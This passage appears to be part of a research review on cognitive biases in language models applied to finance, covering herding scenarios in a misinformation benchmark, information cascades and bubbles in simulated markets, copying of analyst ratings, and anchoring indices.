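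For comparison, 19 volunteers with investment experience judged the English claims from memory. Eleven came from mainland China and two from each of four other regions. Their average true-claim F1 was 0.525 for the Europeans, 0.479 for the Australians, 0.418 for the mainland Chinese, 0.377 for the Emirati group and 0.351 for Asia Pacific, which is roughly the models' range. On false claims the volunteers did worse than the models, scoring between 0.675 and 0.860 against a model average of 0.897. Most groups had only two people, so the regional differences mean very little. The volunteers didn't read the herding story, so their results don't show whether people's scores would drop as the models' did.

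### Counting the "True" answers

A model that always answered "False" would have an F1 of 0 on true claims but 0.913 on false claims (its precision would be 121 out of 144 and its recall 1). This is higher than the tested models' average on false claims (0.897), so a high F1 on false claims is almost no evidence that a model can tell true claims from false ones. On true claims, always answering "True" would give an F1 of 0.275, and tossing a coin would give about 0.24. Three of the 22 models scored lower than the coin toss on true claims even without any scenario.

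Suppose a model recognises 11 of the 23 true claims and wrongly accepts 11 false ones. Its true-claim F1 is 0.49, the same as the models' average. If, after reading a story, it recognises only 5 true claims and wrongly accepts 4 false ones, its true-claim F1 falls to 0.31 and its false-claim F1 rises slightly, from 0.905 to 0.914. The average model's scores changed in nearly the same way. The example model now answers "True" less often, but those answers are correct slightly more often than before (5 times in 9, against 11 in 22).

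The real counts aren't published, but they can be worked out from the two F1 scores and the accuracy figures, because only one combination of whole numbers fits. The table gives these counts for six models.

| Model | "True" answers with no scenario | "True" answers after the retail herding story | True-claim F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, no reasoning | 10 right, 14 wrong | 0 right, 1 wrong | 0.426 → 0 |
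| Qwen3 32B, no reasoning | 11 right, 14 wrong | 3 right, 3 wrong | 0.458 → 0.207 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 right, 11 wrong | 7 right, 2 wrong | 0.667 → 0.437 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 right, 8 wrong | 14 right, 5 wrong | 0.681 → 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13 right, 12 wrong | 10 right, 2 wrong | 0.542 → 0.571 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 13 right, 9 wrong | 16 right, 6 wrong | 0.578 → 0.711 |

Like the other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fewer "True" answers, less than half as many as before. Its F1 rose only because most of the "True" answers it dropped were wrong. DeepSeek Reasoner was an exception. It gave the same number of "True" answers as before, and more of them were right.

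For 12 of the 22 models, the scores fit a clear "True" or "False" answer to every claim, both without a scenario and after the herding story. Together, these models answered "True" 263 times without a scenario and 87 times after the story. Correct "True" answers fell from 140 to 60, and wrong ones from 123 to 27. Overall accuracy rose slightly, from 85.0 to 85.9 per cent, because most of the claims were false and answering "False" more often removed more errors than it added.

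Psychologists have a standard way to separate the two things that could be going on here. Signal detection theory distinguishes how well someone can tell true from false (sensitivity) from how readily they accept anything at all (the criterion). *Fact-check?* describes researchers applying the same distinction to people's judgements of misinformation. The calculation needs two rates, the share of true claims accepted (H) and the share of false claims accepted (F):

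sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A sensitivity of 0 means the model can't tell true claims from false ones at all, and a higher criterion means it is more reluctant to answer "True".

For the 12 models combined, H fell from 51 to 22 per cent and F fell from 8.5 to 1.9 per cent. Sensitivity barely changed, from 1.39 to 1.30, while the criterion more than doubled, from 0.68 to 1.43. Four of the 12 models answered "True" only once after the story, which is too few to estimate their sensitivity. Without those four, sensitivity was 1.55 before the story and 1.53 after.

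On these numbers, the models could distinguish true claims from false ones about as well after the herding story as before it, but their threshold for answering "True" changed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the story damages judgement, although pooling different models is crude and all of them judged the same 23 true claims.

### Do models lean towards "False" anyway?

With no scenario, the 12 models answered "True" 15 per cent of the time, and 16 per cent of the claims are true. They often accepted the wrong claims, but they accepted about the right number. These counts don't support Liu and colleagues' view that the models are conservative even without a scenario, which would be an unprompted bias in the terms used here. Liu and colleagues base that view on the models' scores, which are around 0.9 on false claims and around 0.5 on true ones.

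Much of the gap between the two scores comes from the mix of claims. When true claims are rare, even a modest rate of accepting false claims can produce enough wrong "True" answers to outnumber the correct ones, which lowers precision. The 12 models' combined scores were 0.52 on true claims and 0.91 on false ones. With equal numbers of true and false claims and unchanged acceptance rates, the scores would have been about 0.64 and 0.76.

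Other fact-checking studies disagree about whether models judge true or false claims less accurately. *Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (2025) gave models a claim along with a related fact-checking article. The larger models did well on fake news but markedly worse on true news, where small models trained for the task easily beat them. *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports* (2025) found instead that GPT and GLM models were right more often when the claim was true. It attributes this to true statements being more likely to appear in the training data.

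*Fact-check?* cites a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles in which people recognised true news less well than false news. So a model that is poor at accepting true claims would share that weakness with people.

A simpler explanation may also be that some models prefer one answer word. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate lean towards "No" on yes-or-no questions in every model it tested, though larger models usually favoured one option less than smaller ones did. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) looked for the human habit of agreeing with whatever a question suggests. It found that the models leaned towards the word "no", whatever "no" implied for the question, and had no general habit of agreeing or disagreeing.

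This lean isn't universal. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found that models favoured "yes" on ordinary logic problems but leaned towards rejecting claims about what must be the case. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models strongly prefer "yes" and others "no", and that current reasoning models still have extreme preferences of this kind. An average can hide such a preference, so the benchmark compares models against a baseline that uses the lower of two accuracies, one for questions whose answer is "yes" and one for questions whose answer is "no". MFMD-Scen's separate F1 scores serve a similar purpose.

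None of these studies tests a herding story, so they can't explain why one scenario changes models' judgements more than another. They suggest how a story irrelevant to a claim could still change a model's verdict on it. If a model is uncertain and biased towards one answer, almost anything that makes it more uncertain might tip it towards that answer. This would fit the results for Qwen3, where the smaller models collapsed to "False" while most of the larger ones shifted less.

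### Why would a crowd make a model more sceptical?

The story didn't make the models herd. Herding should make a popular rumour easier to accept, but the models became less willing to accept claims, and the friends in the story have no opinion on those claims.

In their introduction, Liu and colleagues describe models retreating to "skepticism-heavy defaults", which fits the results better than their reading that herding constrains judgement. The best case for that reading is that the story describes someone who invests in things they know little about, and a model playing that person might judge badly. But the models fell for far fewer scams, when a naive investor should fall for more.

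The alternative explanation raised earlier is that the models treated the online hype as a sign of a scam. Pump-and-dump schemes, in which promoters talk up a share in order to sell it, often involve a surge of chatter about the stock, and many of the claims themselves look like scams. *Fact-check?* cites survey experiments that found a similar effect in people. Fact-checks, media literacy training and news coverage of misinformation made participants less likely to believe false information, but also made accurate information seem less credible to them.

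Other results in the same benchmark count against this explanation. The implicit herding text for professionals describes several large funds moving money into a sector, without any hype, and it lowered the average by 0.176. The scenario for American retail investors has plenty of hype, including "dramatic predictions, and claims of guaranteed profits", and it raised the average by 0.035. The American professional text also mentions media hype, and it raised the average by 0.026. If talk of easy money made models suspicious, the two American scenarios should have been among those that lowered the average most.

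Another possible explanation is that scores fall when a scenario reports an event. Eleven of the 15 implicit scenarios do so: a trade that made or lost money, a share price that hit $200, or moves by funds or competitors. In English, all 11 lowered the average score. The other four, which are the three confirmation bias texts and the anchoring text for professionals, describe only a standing belief, a habit or a type of business. All four left the average score unchanged or slightly higher. In each of the other three languages, the same four are among the five mildest scenarios. The regional scenarios also describe standing conditions, and their effects are small too.

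The prompt asks the model to take the scenario into account, and a model could reasonably interpret this to mean that the scenario is the evidence. It would then look for support for a claim about McDonald's in a story about friends and a new company, find none, and answer "False". Texts that report events look more like evidence than texts that describe a personality, so they should cause more of these errors. If so, the result comes from a misreading of the task and has little to do with herding or scams.

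The pattern behind this explanation came from looking at the results, so it needs a fresh test before anyone relies on it. It is weaker in the explicit versions, where the retail anchoring text mostly describes a habit and still lowers the English average by 0.087. It also doesn't explain why a text about selling at a loss last week lowers the average by only 0.026, while one about friends buying shares lowers it by 0.184. Crowds may have an additional effect, or the difference may be an accident of wording. These data can't separate the two possibilities, because each combination of role, bias and version has exactly one text.

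Length is a less likely explanation. The herding story is 39 words long, and the regional texts for American and European retail investors, at more than 30 words each, had little effect. But these regional texts can't fully replace the missing neutral scenario, because they have financial content too.

### An experiment that would decide

Testing the explanations against each other requires changing one part of the prompt at a time. In MFMD-Scen, a model that rejects a claim always uses the word "False", which is always the second of the two options in the prompt. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates these factors in moral questions by varying the verdict, the answer word and the order of the options independently. It also rewrites each question in several logically equivalent forms. Across ten leading models and 1.35 million trials, it found that biases which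 looked alike had different causes in different models. The largest biases came almost entirely from the surface form of the answer.

For the herding result, the most useful change would be the one suggested earlier, giving the friends a view on the claim itself. Other versions would keep the friends but remove the online chatter, or keep the chatter but remove the friends. The control story about gardening friends, written to the same length, would show what any story does. Half the prompts would leave out the request to take the scenario into account, and some would ask for "A" or "B" in place of "True" or "False", swapping the letters half the time. The explanations then make different predictions:

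| Explanation | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The model herds | It accepts more claims when the friends believe them and fewer when they doubt them |
| The model treats hype as a warning | It rejects more claims whenever the online chatter is present, whatever the friends think |
| The model mistakes the story for evidence | It rejects more claims after any story, gardening included, and the effect shrinks when the prompt stops asking it to use the scenario |
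| The model falls back on a favourite word | The effect shrinks or disappears when the answers are "A" and "B" |

More than one of these could be true, and the answer could differ between models. Qwen3 14B, which answered "True" once in 144 tries, may not have the same problem as Llama 3.3 70B.

The test also needs more true claims. If a model recognises about half of them, the 95 per cent margin of error on its recognition rate is about 20 percentage points either way with 23 claims, and about 7 points with 200. The test also needs several wordings of each story, because changing a single verb shifted individual models' results by about 0.06 on average.

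In *MFMDQwen*, a follow-up from the same research group, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 8B to detect financial misinformation, using 115 of the 144 claims in each language along with several other datasets. On the 29 English claims held back for testing, the trained model's F1 scores for true and false claims averaged 0.756, compared with 0.628 for the untrained model without reasoning. Only four or five of those 29 claims are true, so one or two answers could account for the improvement. The paper doesn't report how the trained model performs when a herding story precedes the claim.

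An easy first step would be to rerun the original 144 claims, keeping the herding story but deleting the request to take it into account. If most of the "True" answers return, the biggest effect in the benchmark is largely due to that one sentence in the prompt.

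## Following analysts and other traders

Unlike MFMD-Scen's herding story, several experiments give the model someone to follow, either earlier traders who bought or sold the same asset or an analyst who rated the same share. The models ignored a crowd they should have followed in some of these experiments and copied a worthless opinion in others.

### When copying is the right choice

Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal probability. Traders act in turn, and each gets a private signal, "high" or "low", that is right 70 per cent of the time. They can see the earlier trades but not the signals behind them. The first two traders buy, so both probably saw "high", but the third trader sees "low".

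Each "high" multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by 7/3, and each "low" multiplies them by 3/7. Starting from even odds, the third trader gets:

7/3 × 7/3 × 3/7 = 7/3

The asset then has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 100, so it is worth 70 on average. If the price stays at 50, the third trader should buy despite the "low" signal.

The third trader would also have bought after a "high" signal, so the fourth trader learns nothing new from this purchase. The fourth trader is therefore in the same position as the third and should also buy, as should everyone afterwards, even if they all see "low". This is an information cascade. Every trader in it behaves sensibly, but they are all relying on just two signals, and both may be wrong. The probability that both are correct is 49 per cent and the probability that both are wrong is 9 per cent, so about 16 per cent of these cascades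 (9 in 58) go the wrong way.

Now suppose that a market maker, who quotes the price, resets it to the asset's expected value after every trade. Two purchases raise the price from 50 to about 84.5, because the odds are now 49 to 9. A third trader who sees "low" still values the asset at 70 and should sell, while one who sees "high" would value it at about 93 and should buy. Each trade therefore reveals the trader's signal, and no cascade begins. Because the price already reflects the earlier trades, a trader who saw "low" but copied the earlier buyers would pay about 84.5 for an asset they value at 70.

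### Models in place of finance professionals

Hansen and Lee (2025), at the Federal Reserve, ran this kind of market with language models in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated a 2009 experiment by Cipriani and Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded in groups of eight. They replaced the professionals with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro, all well behind today's models.

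Before learning their signal, traders stated whether they would buy, sell or do nothing after a good signal and after a bad one. A trader who would buy in both cases is in a cascade, because the signal doesn't change the decision. Buying in both cases counts as herding if most earlier traders bought and as contrarian trading if most sold.

Hansen and Lee used three pricing rules. A responsive price adjusts fully to each trade, so herding is never profitable. A sluggish price adjusts too little because the market maker assumes that most trades are random. By the paper's formulas, two purchases raise a sluggish price only to about 58, but a trader with a bad signal should then value the asset at about 69, so herding is profitable. Herding is also profitable when the price is fixed, as in the example above.

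| Pricing rule | Traders | Follow their signal | Follow one signal, do nothing on the other | Same trade whatever the signal | Never trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsive | Professionals | 45.7% | 19.6% | 19.0% | 12.3% |
| Responsive | Models | 61.0% | 29.5% | 9.4% | 0.1% |
| Sluggish | Professionals | 50.9% | 20.1% | 12.0% | 16.5% |
| Sluggish | Models | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed | Models | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% |

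Overall, the paper reports that models followed their own signals in 61 to 97 per cent of decisions, compared with 46 to 51 per cent for people. It gives cascade rates of 0 to 9 per cent for models and around 20 per cent for people, although the human rate was only 12 per cent with the sluggish price.

Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", which is accurate only with the responsive price. The models easily beat the professionals by that standard. With the sluggish price, however, herding was the best choice in 37 per cent of the models' decisions, and they never did it. With the fixed price, they failed to herd when it was the best choice in 38 per cent of all their decisions. A trader who maximised profit would have scored far below 97 per cent on this measure.

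The averages also hide large differences between models. With the responsive price, Llama 3 followed its signals 98 per cent of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 71 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Nova Pro did so 37 and 38 per cent of the time, less than the professionals, mostly because they often declined to trade on one of the two signals.

### Why the models missed the crowd's information

Hansen and Lee asked the models to explain each decision and then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet classify the explanations. In about 63 per cent of them, the trader had worked out the asset's value only from its own signal. This is a simple calculation, in which a good signal gives an expected value of 70 (0.7 × 100) and a bad one gives 30. Only 10 to 24 per cent of the explanations referred to the market trend or the earlier trades.

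This shortcut also explains the models' cascades, all of which went against the crowd. In one game, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. One model's answer was to buy even on a bad signal, on the grounds that the asset was still worth 30. But the low price already reflected other traders' bad signals, and another bad signal should have cut the estimate to about 7.

Llama 3's behaviour is harder to explain. It valued the asset from its signal alone in at most 14 per cent of its explanations, and with the fixed price it considered the market's history in two-thirds of them. Yet it never herded, so it evidently mentioned the crowd in its explanations without using it to decide.

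General instructions to make money had little effect. Hansen and Lee gave the models several roles, including a professional trained to maximise the firm's profits and a person partly driven by "greed and fear", and the models traded much as before. Making the game's currency worthless, or each unit worth a million pounds, also made little difference to their trading.

Telling the models when to herd worked better. In this version, the prompt stated that it was optimal to "follow the herd" whenever the theory implied it. With the sluggish price, the models then herded in 47 per cent of decisions, out of the 82 per cent in which it was the best choice. These opportunities became more common because herding makes the trading history lopsided, which makes further herding worthwhile. Nova Pro still never herded. The average expected payoff per decision rose from 3.8 to 15.0 units, so ignoring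 the crowd had reduced the models' payoffs. But this version tested whether models take advice, so it doesn't show that they could spot a profitable herd themselves.

The colour of the signal also affected the models' decisions, though it should not matter. In the main experiment, white was good news and blue was bad. Making good news green and bad news red changed little. When Hansen and Lee reversed those colours, so that red meant good news, the share of decisions that followed the signal fell from 61 to 20 per cent with the responsive price and from 97 to 51 per cent with the sluggish one.

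Claude 3.5 Sonnet now got every decision backwards, buying on bad news and selling on good, although the instructions spelled out what each colour meant. Its decisions made up about a quarter of the total. Llama 3 often bought on either colour. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most advanced of the four, traded much as it had before. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reversal is a clear example of a contextual bias that a newer model did not share.

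### Copying an analyst's rating

*Fin-Bias* gives models an opinion to follow instead of a series of trades. It uses 8,868 analyst reports from Yahoo Finance, each about 4,000 tokens long (roughly 3,000 words). Each report opens with a sentence giving the analyst's rating, such as "We are maintaining our HOLD rating on Oracle Corp." The models read each report with the original rating, with that sentence removed, and with a false rating, such as SELL for Oracle. The prompt asks for the model's "own investment rating" of bullish, neutral or bearish.

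GPT-5 agreed with the analysts on 94.6 per cent of reports when it could see their rating and on 87.4 per cent when it couldn't. Only the difference, about 7 percentage points, can be attributed to the rating itself. The average difference across the 19 models in the paper's results is about 11 points. A model can agree with the analysts without copying their rating because the rest of the report supports the same conclusion. Even a model that always answered "bullish" would match 72 per cent of the ratings.

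GPT-5 matched the false rating in 33.5 per cent of cases. The paper reports an average of about 30 per cent across all models, but the figures in its table average 38 per cent. The rates range from 11 per cent for Gemma 7B to 60 per cent for Mistral 7B. Model size is a poor predictor of the rate, since GPT-4 matched the false rating in 49 per cent of cases.

GPT-5 would have matched some of the false ratings without seeing them. Without a rating, it disagreed with the analyst on 12.6 per cent of reports, and its answer could have matched a false rating by accident only on those reports. Even if all of them had matched, the false rating must have changed GPT-5's answer on at least a fifth of the reports. That is far more than the 7 points for real ratings, but real ratings could change fewer answers because GPT-5 already agreed with most of them.

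Gemma 7B matched 98 per cent of the real ratings it was given but only 11 per cent of the false ones, so a model that follows real ratings doesn't necessarily follow false ones. When the rating conflicted with the report, the model's answer usually agreed with the report.

### Were the ratings worth copying?

Following a real rating makes sense only if such ratings have some predictive value.

*Fin-Bias* compares the ratings with how each share performed over the next 60 trading days, after adjusting for the overall market. Within each year, the best 30 per cent of results count as bullish, the worst 30 per cent as bearish and the middle 40 per cent as neutral. The analysts were right 33.1 per cent of the time. Nearly all the models scored between 32 and 34 per cent when they could see the analyst's rating.

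Always answering "neutral" would have scored 40 per cent. No model's average reached that, even after the paper's attempts to stop the copying.

This baseline is a little unfair to analysts, who seldom try to sort shares into a fixed 30/40/30 split. A fairer comparison assigns ratings at random but keeps the analysts' own mix (72 per cent bullish, 27 per cent neutral and almost none bearish). Those random ratings would be right 32.8 per cent of the time, against 33.1 per cent for the analysts, a difference well within the margin of error. The analysts' ratings therefore contained almost no information about the next three months and were not worth copying on this test, though they may do better over longer periods.

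The agreement scores are much better evidence of copying than the similar accuracy of models and analysts, which the paper treats as a sign of strong herding. Anyone who shared the analysts' optimism and knew nothing about future returns would also have an accuracy of about 33 per cent.

Without the rating, several small models fell to about 27 per cent accuracy, and the paper concludes that they rely on human opinions to perform well. But answers unrelated to returns should score at least 30 per cent, because even the rarest outcomes occur that often. If a model reliably scored lower, its answers would carry useful information about returns, but in the wrong direction. Or, more mundanely, some answers may have been in the wrong format and counted as errors. Either way, the loss of nearly worthless ratings is unlikely to explain the drop.

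### Could the models have known what happened next?

The sample reports in *Fin-Bias* include two from 2020, one about Oracle's deal with TikTok and one about Bank of America's results early in the pandemic. The reports keep the company names. The models came out years later, so their training text could easily have included news about how these companies fared.

Look-ahead bias occurs when a forecast is tested in a way that lets it use information from after the forecast date. Kong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration*, reviewed 164 conference papers on language models in finance and found that only 26.8 per cent acknowledged this bias. They also warn against relying on a model's stated training cutoff, because models can sometimes state specific facts about later events.

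Look-ahead bias is less of a worry here because knowing later returns should make a model more accurate, and these models did no better than chance. They either hadn't memorised the returns or didn't connect them with the reports. The bias is even less likely to explain the effect of a rating on a model's answers, since the company and the date are the same in all three versions of a report.

### Why copy an opinion but not a trade?

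Hansen and Lee's models gave too little weight to other traders, while those in *Fin-Bias* often gave too much to an analyst. Neither study tests why, but differences between the two tasks may help explain the contrast.

A trade is indirect evidence, so to learn from a purchase, a model has to infer which signal probably led to it and combine that signal with its own. A model can follow a rating without this inference, because "bullish" is already one of the three permitted answers. The trading game also gives the exact accuracy of the model's private signal, so the model can easily rely on that signal instead of reasoning about the other traders.

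In *Fin-Bias*, nearly all the model's information about the company comes from the analyst whose rating it is supposed to judge. Agreeing with that analyst isn't quite herding in the economists' sense, which involves overriding private information. Training that rewards agreement with opinions may also make the model more likely to follow the analyst.

Yee and Koh's results don't fit this explanation very well. Their models herded too often even though they saw only the crowd's choices. The assigned profile also made a large difference, whereas Hansen and Lee's roles had almost no effect. The experiments used different models, prompts and tasks, so it is hard to say which difference matters.

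A direct test would change only the form of the evidence. In the trading game, researchers could tell the model that an earlier trader saw a good signal, rather than that the trader bought. In the analyst task, they could replace a false SELL rating with a false statement that the analyst had sold the shares. If models are better at copying opinions than learning from actions, they should respond more to the stated signal than to the purchase, and more to the rating than to the sale.

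### Do markets of models form bubbles?

Hansen and Lee suggest that asset price bubbles could be less common if traders rarely herd. But bubbles don't require private signals or cascades. People may buy an asset because its price has been rising and they expect it to keep rising.

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, used a classic experiment in which people usually produce price bubbles. Traders can hold cash or shares. Each period, cash earns 5 per cent interest and each share pays an average dividend of 0.7. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. Since 5 per cent of 14 is 0.7, a share is worth 14 throughout, and nobody has a good reason to pay much more.

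Henning and colleagues filled each market with 20 copies of the same model and compared the results with 19 human markets. The average human price was typically about 21 units (the square root of the paper's mean squared error) away from 14, compared with less than 1 unit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Grok-2 produced a bubble and a crash, Mistral Large a smaller bubble, and GPT-3.5 a steady rise without a crash. Even GPT-3.5's prices were typically only 5 units away from 14. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before correcting.

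When all six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two of three markets, and the third had a bubble. Henning and colleagues described the models' behaviour as "textbook-rational" overall, a conclusion that now looks too general.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, tested 15 models in a market where expectations feed directly into prices. Six forecasters predict the next price, and a formula sets the current one:

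price = (average forecast + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects 5 per cent interest. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is exactly 60, the asset's fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98, so an over-optimistic forecast nearly comes true. Forecasters earn more for smaller errors. They don't know the formula and can't see one another's forecasts.

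Saxena and colleagues counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. Five of six human groups had produced one in the original experiment. The models varied a great deal when all six forecasters were copies of the same one:

| Result | Models |
|---|---|
| A bubble in every run | o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think, Qwen3-14B |
| A bubble in 40 per cent of runs | Qwen3-32B |
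| Prices at or very near 60 | GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash |
| No bubbles, but mostly biased forecasts | GPT-4.1, GPT-4o Mini, Gemma, OLMO-Instruct, Qwen2.5, R1-Llama, R1-Qwen |

Saxena and colleagues argue that bubbles come from models of middling ability, because weak models don't extrapolate a trend strongly enough and the strongest work out that the asset is worth 60. In support, Qwen3-14B stopped producing bubbles when the researchers switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

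Although o3 is a capable model, it produced a bubble every time. It also recognised the experiment and could state its main result, so it may have been reproducing its training data. Gemini 3 Flash recognised the experiment too, and sometimes cited the price formula, which wasn't in the prompt. Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles were the most like those of the human groups, showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

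Real markets won't consist of copies of one model, so the mixed markets are more informative. Saxena and colleagues combined six models, of which only Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think had formed bubbles when trading with copies of themselves. Bubbles appeared in about half of the 50 mixed runs, some of them after a long calm period. This result comes from one mix, and the researchers don't claim that all mixed markets are so unpredictable.

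Strong models didn't reliably stabilize the market. When Saxena and colleagues put a single Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B, the added model began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. The switch was sensible because a forecaster earns nothing when the error exceeds 7, so a forecast of 60 earns nothing while the price is in the hundreds.

Gemini 3 Flash went further and tried to predict the other forecasters' predictions. It earned an average of 535 per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen models around it, and the bubbles became shorter and sharper. GPT-5 Mini adapted more cautiously. It earned only 320, and the bubbles took longer to form than with six Qwen models.

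Following the crowd is also rational when other traders know nothing useful about the asset, if their expectations set its price. In Hansen and Lee's market, by contrast, other traders matter because they know something about the asset.

### Do model traders pool what they know?

Ideally, a market combines information that no single trader has. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested this in prediction markets, where a share pays 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if no. The answer depends on three yes-or-no facts, and three traders act in turn. Together, the traders always know enough to answer the question.

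The first wave had 1,772 markets and eight models, from small open ones to GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows the final price of the correct outcome in the median market. A price of 1 means complete success, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

| Difficulty | What each trader knows | The share pays 1 if | The true facts | Median price of the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One fact | At least two are "yes" | All "yes" | Almost 1 |
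| Medium | One fact | All three are "yes" | Two "yes", one "no" | Almost 1 |
| Hard | One fact | All three are "yes" | All "yes" | 0.73 |
| Very hard | Two facts | Exactly two are "yes" | All "yes" | 0.5 |

In the easy market, the first trader knows one "yes" and should move the price to 0.75. The next trader also knows one "yes", and should infer the first trader's "yes" from the price and move it to 1. If the second trader ignored the price, it would stay at 0.75. The more capable models closely followed the ideal path, which is decent evidence that they learned from one another's trades.

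Hansen and Lee's models showed little sign of doing this. One possible reason is that their signals are wrong 30 per cent of the time, which makes each trade harder to interpret, while the facts in Galanis's markets are certain. Another is that some of Galanis's models are newer.

The medium market is a weaker test, because the last trader knows the "no" and can settle the question alone.

In the very hard market, traders must learn from a price that doesn't move. Each trader knows the other two traders' facts but not their own. The first trader sees two "yes" facts and can't tell whether the total is two or three, so sets the price at 0.5. Everyone can infer from this price that the first trader did not see two "no" facts, which would have made the price 0.

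The second trader also sees two "yes" facts and leaves the price at 0.5. If the third trader's fact had been "no", the second trader could have ruled out a second "no" and moved the price to either 1 or 0. The third trader can therefore infer from the unchanged price that the missing fact is "yes". Since all three facts are "yes", the share pays nothing and the price should fall to 0.

This is a version of a well-known logic puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat except their own. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked about it separately, but none of them seemed to recognise it in the market. People also rarely manage more than two steps of reasoning about what others know.

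Letting the traders post public comments didn't help, although an honest exchange would have settled every question. The comments were generally shorter than the traders' private notes and left information out. Telling traders to plan ahead, giving them more rounds or describing what had happened in earlier markets didn't measurably help either.

More capable teams did better on average, mainly because fewer of their markets ended with a price implying that the wrong answer was almost certain. This extreme error occurred in more than 19 per cent of the very hard markets, compared with as few as 1.4 per cent of the easy ones. Greater capability had no clear effect on the median market.

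In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models pooled information more often than the earlier ones in the three easier types of market, but not in the very hard one. When they failed there, they tended to leave the price near 0.5, whereas the earlier models had often been confidently wrong. A price near 0.5 is less harmful to someone relying on it, because it doesn't imply that the answer is known.

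## Anchoring on prices and other numbers

A number in the prompt can anchor a model's estimate, shifting it even if the number has nothing to do with the question. An analyst's rating, by contrast, is at least an opinion about the share. Psychologists measure anchoring with a simple index, which can be used on models unchanged. Whether a high score is a mistake depends on where the number came from.

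### The anchoring index

In the standard test, the experimenter asks whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number, the anchor, and then asks for an estimate of the quantity. Some participants get a high anchor and others a low one. The experimenter can ask a model the same question many times with each anchor.

Suppose the question is what a company's shares are worth. After "Is it more or less than $120?", the model's typical estimate is $98. After the same question with $60, it is $83. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the anchors:

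(98 − 83) ÷ (120 − 60) = 15 ÷ 60 = 0.25

An index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and an index of 1 means the estimate moved dollar for dollar with the anchor. In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment, the guesses were 45 after an anchor of 65 and 25 after an anchor of 10, which gives an index of 20 ÷ 55, or 0.36.

The index can also be read as the weight given to the anchor. An investor who thought the shares were worth about $91, and gave that opinion three-quarters of the weight and the anchor one-quarter, would arrive at the same estimates of $98 and $83.

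The index doesn't apply to MFMD-Scen's anchoring stories, most of which lowered true-claim scores, because the answers there aren't numbers. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because if the shares are worth $98, the high anchor made the answer more accurate.

### When a number is evidence

The $120 deserves no weight if it came from a wheel of fortune, but it may deserve some if it is last year's high. Someone valuing the company without a recent price learns that buyers were willing to pay $120 not long ago, and it is sensible to move towards that figure. Someone who can see today's price learns much less, because that price already reflects what has happened since. An index of 0.25 could therefore reflect a mistake in one case and good judgement in another.

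Even the number in the standard anchoring question may be relevant. People seldom ask whether a share is worth more or less than $120 if it trades at $3, so a model could reasonably treat the number as a hint about the share's value.

One way round this is to keep the number and change its source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) does this with 50 factual questions and recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The high anchor is 1.5 times the true answer and the low anchor is the true answer divided by 1.5. One version of the prompt describes the number as the output of an unrelated random number generator, and the other describes it as a figure from a reliable reference source. Subtracting the index for the first version from the index for the second shows how well a model distinguishes evidence from noise.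 A model that already knows the answer can ignore the number in both versions, so a difference of zero isn't always a failure.

Jhang uses logarithms to base the index on proportional changes, which makes questions about small and large quantities comparable. In the share example, the index is ln(98/83) ÷ ln(120/60), or 0.24.

Earlier scores are another borderline case. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), models graded work with and without information about a previous score. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades when they had this information, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades changed the most. The paper does not attribute the whole shift to the score, because the prompt also presented the work as a revision. A previous grade may also deserve some weight if the grader was competent. An analyst model is in a similar situation when it reads last quarter's price target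 before setting a new one.

### How strongly models anchor

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, tested 11 models on 100 questions that DeepSeek-R1 drafted and people filtered and checked. Sixty use the two-step test, for example asking whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other 40 begin with an irrelevant statement, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about a pelican's weight.

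The researchers asked each question 100 times per condition. They counted a two-step question as anchored if the difference between the high and low groups was statistically significant and the index was above 0.4. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Average index, two-step questions | Two-step questions anchored | Irrelevant-number questions anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63% | 34% |
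| GPT-4o mini | 0.48 | 48% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 37% | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33% | 5% |
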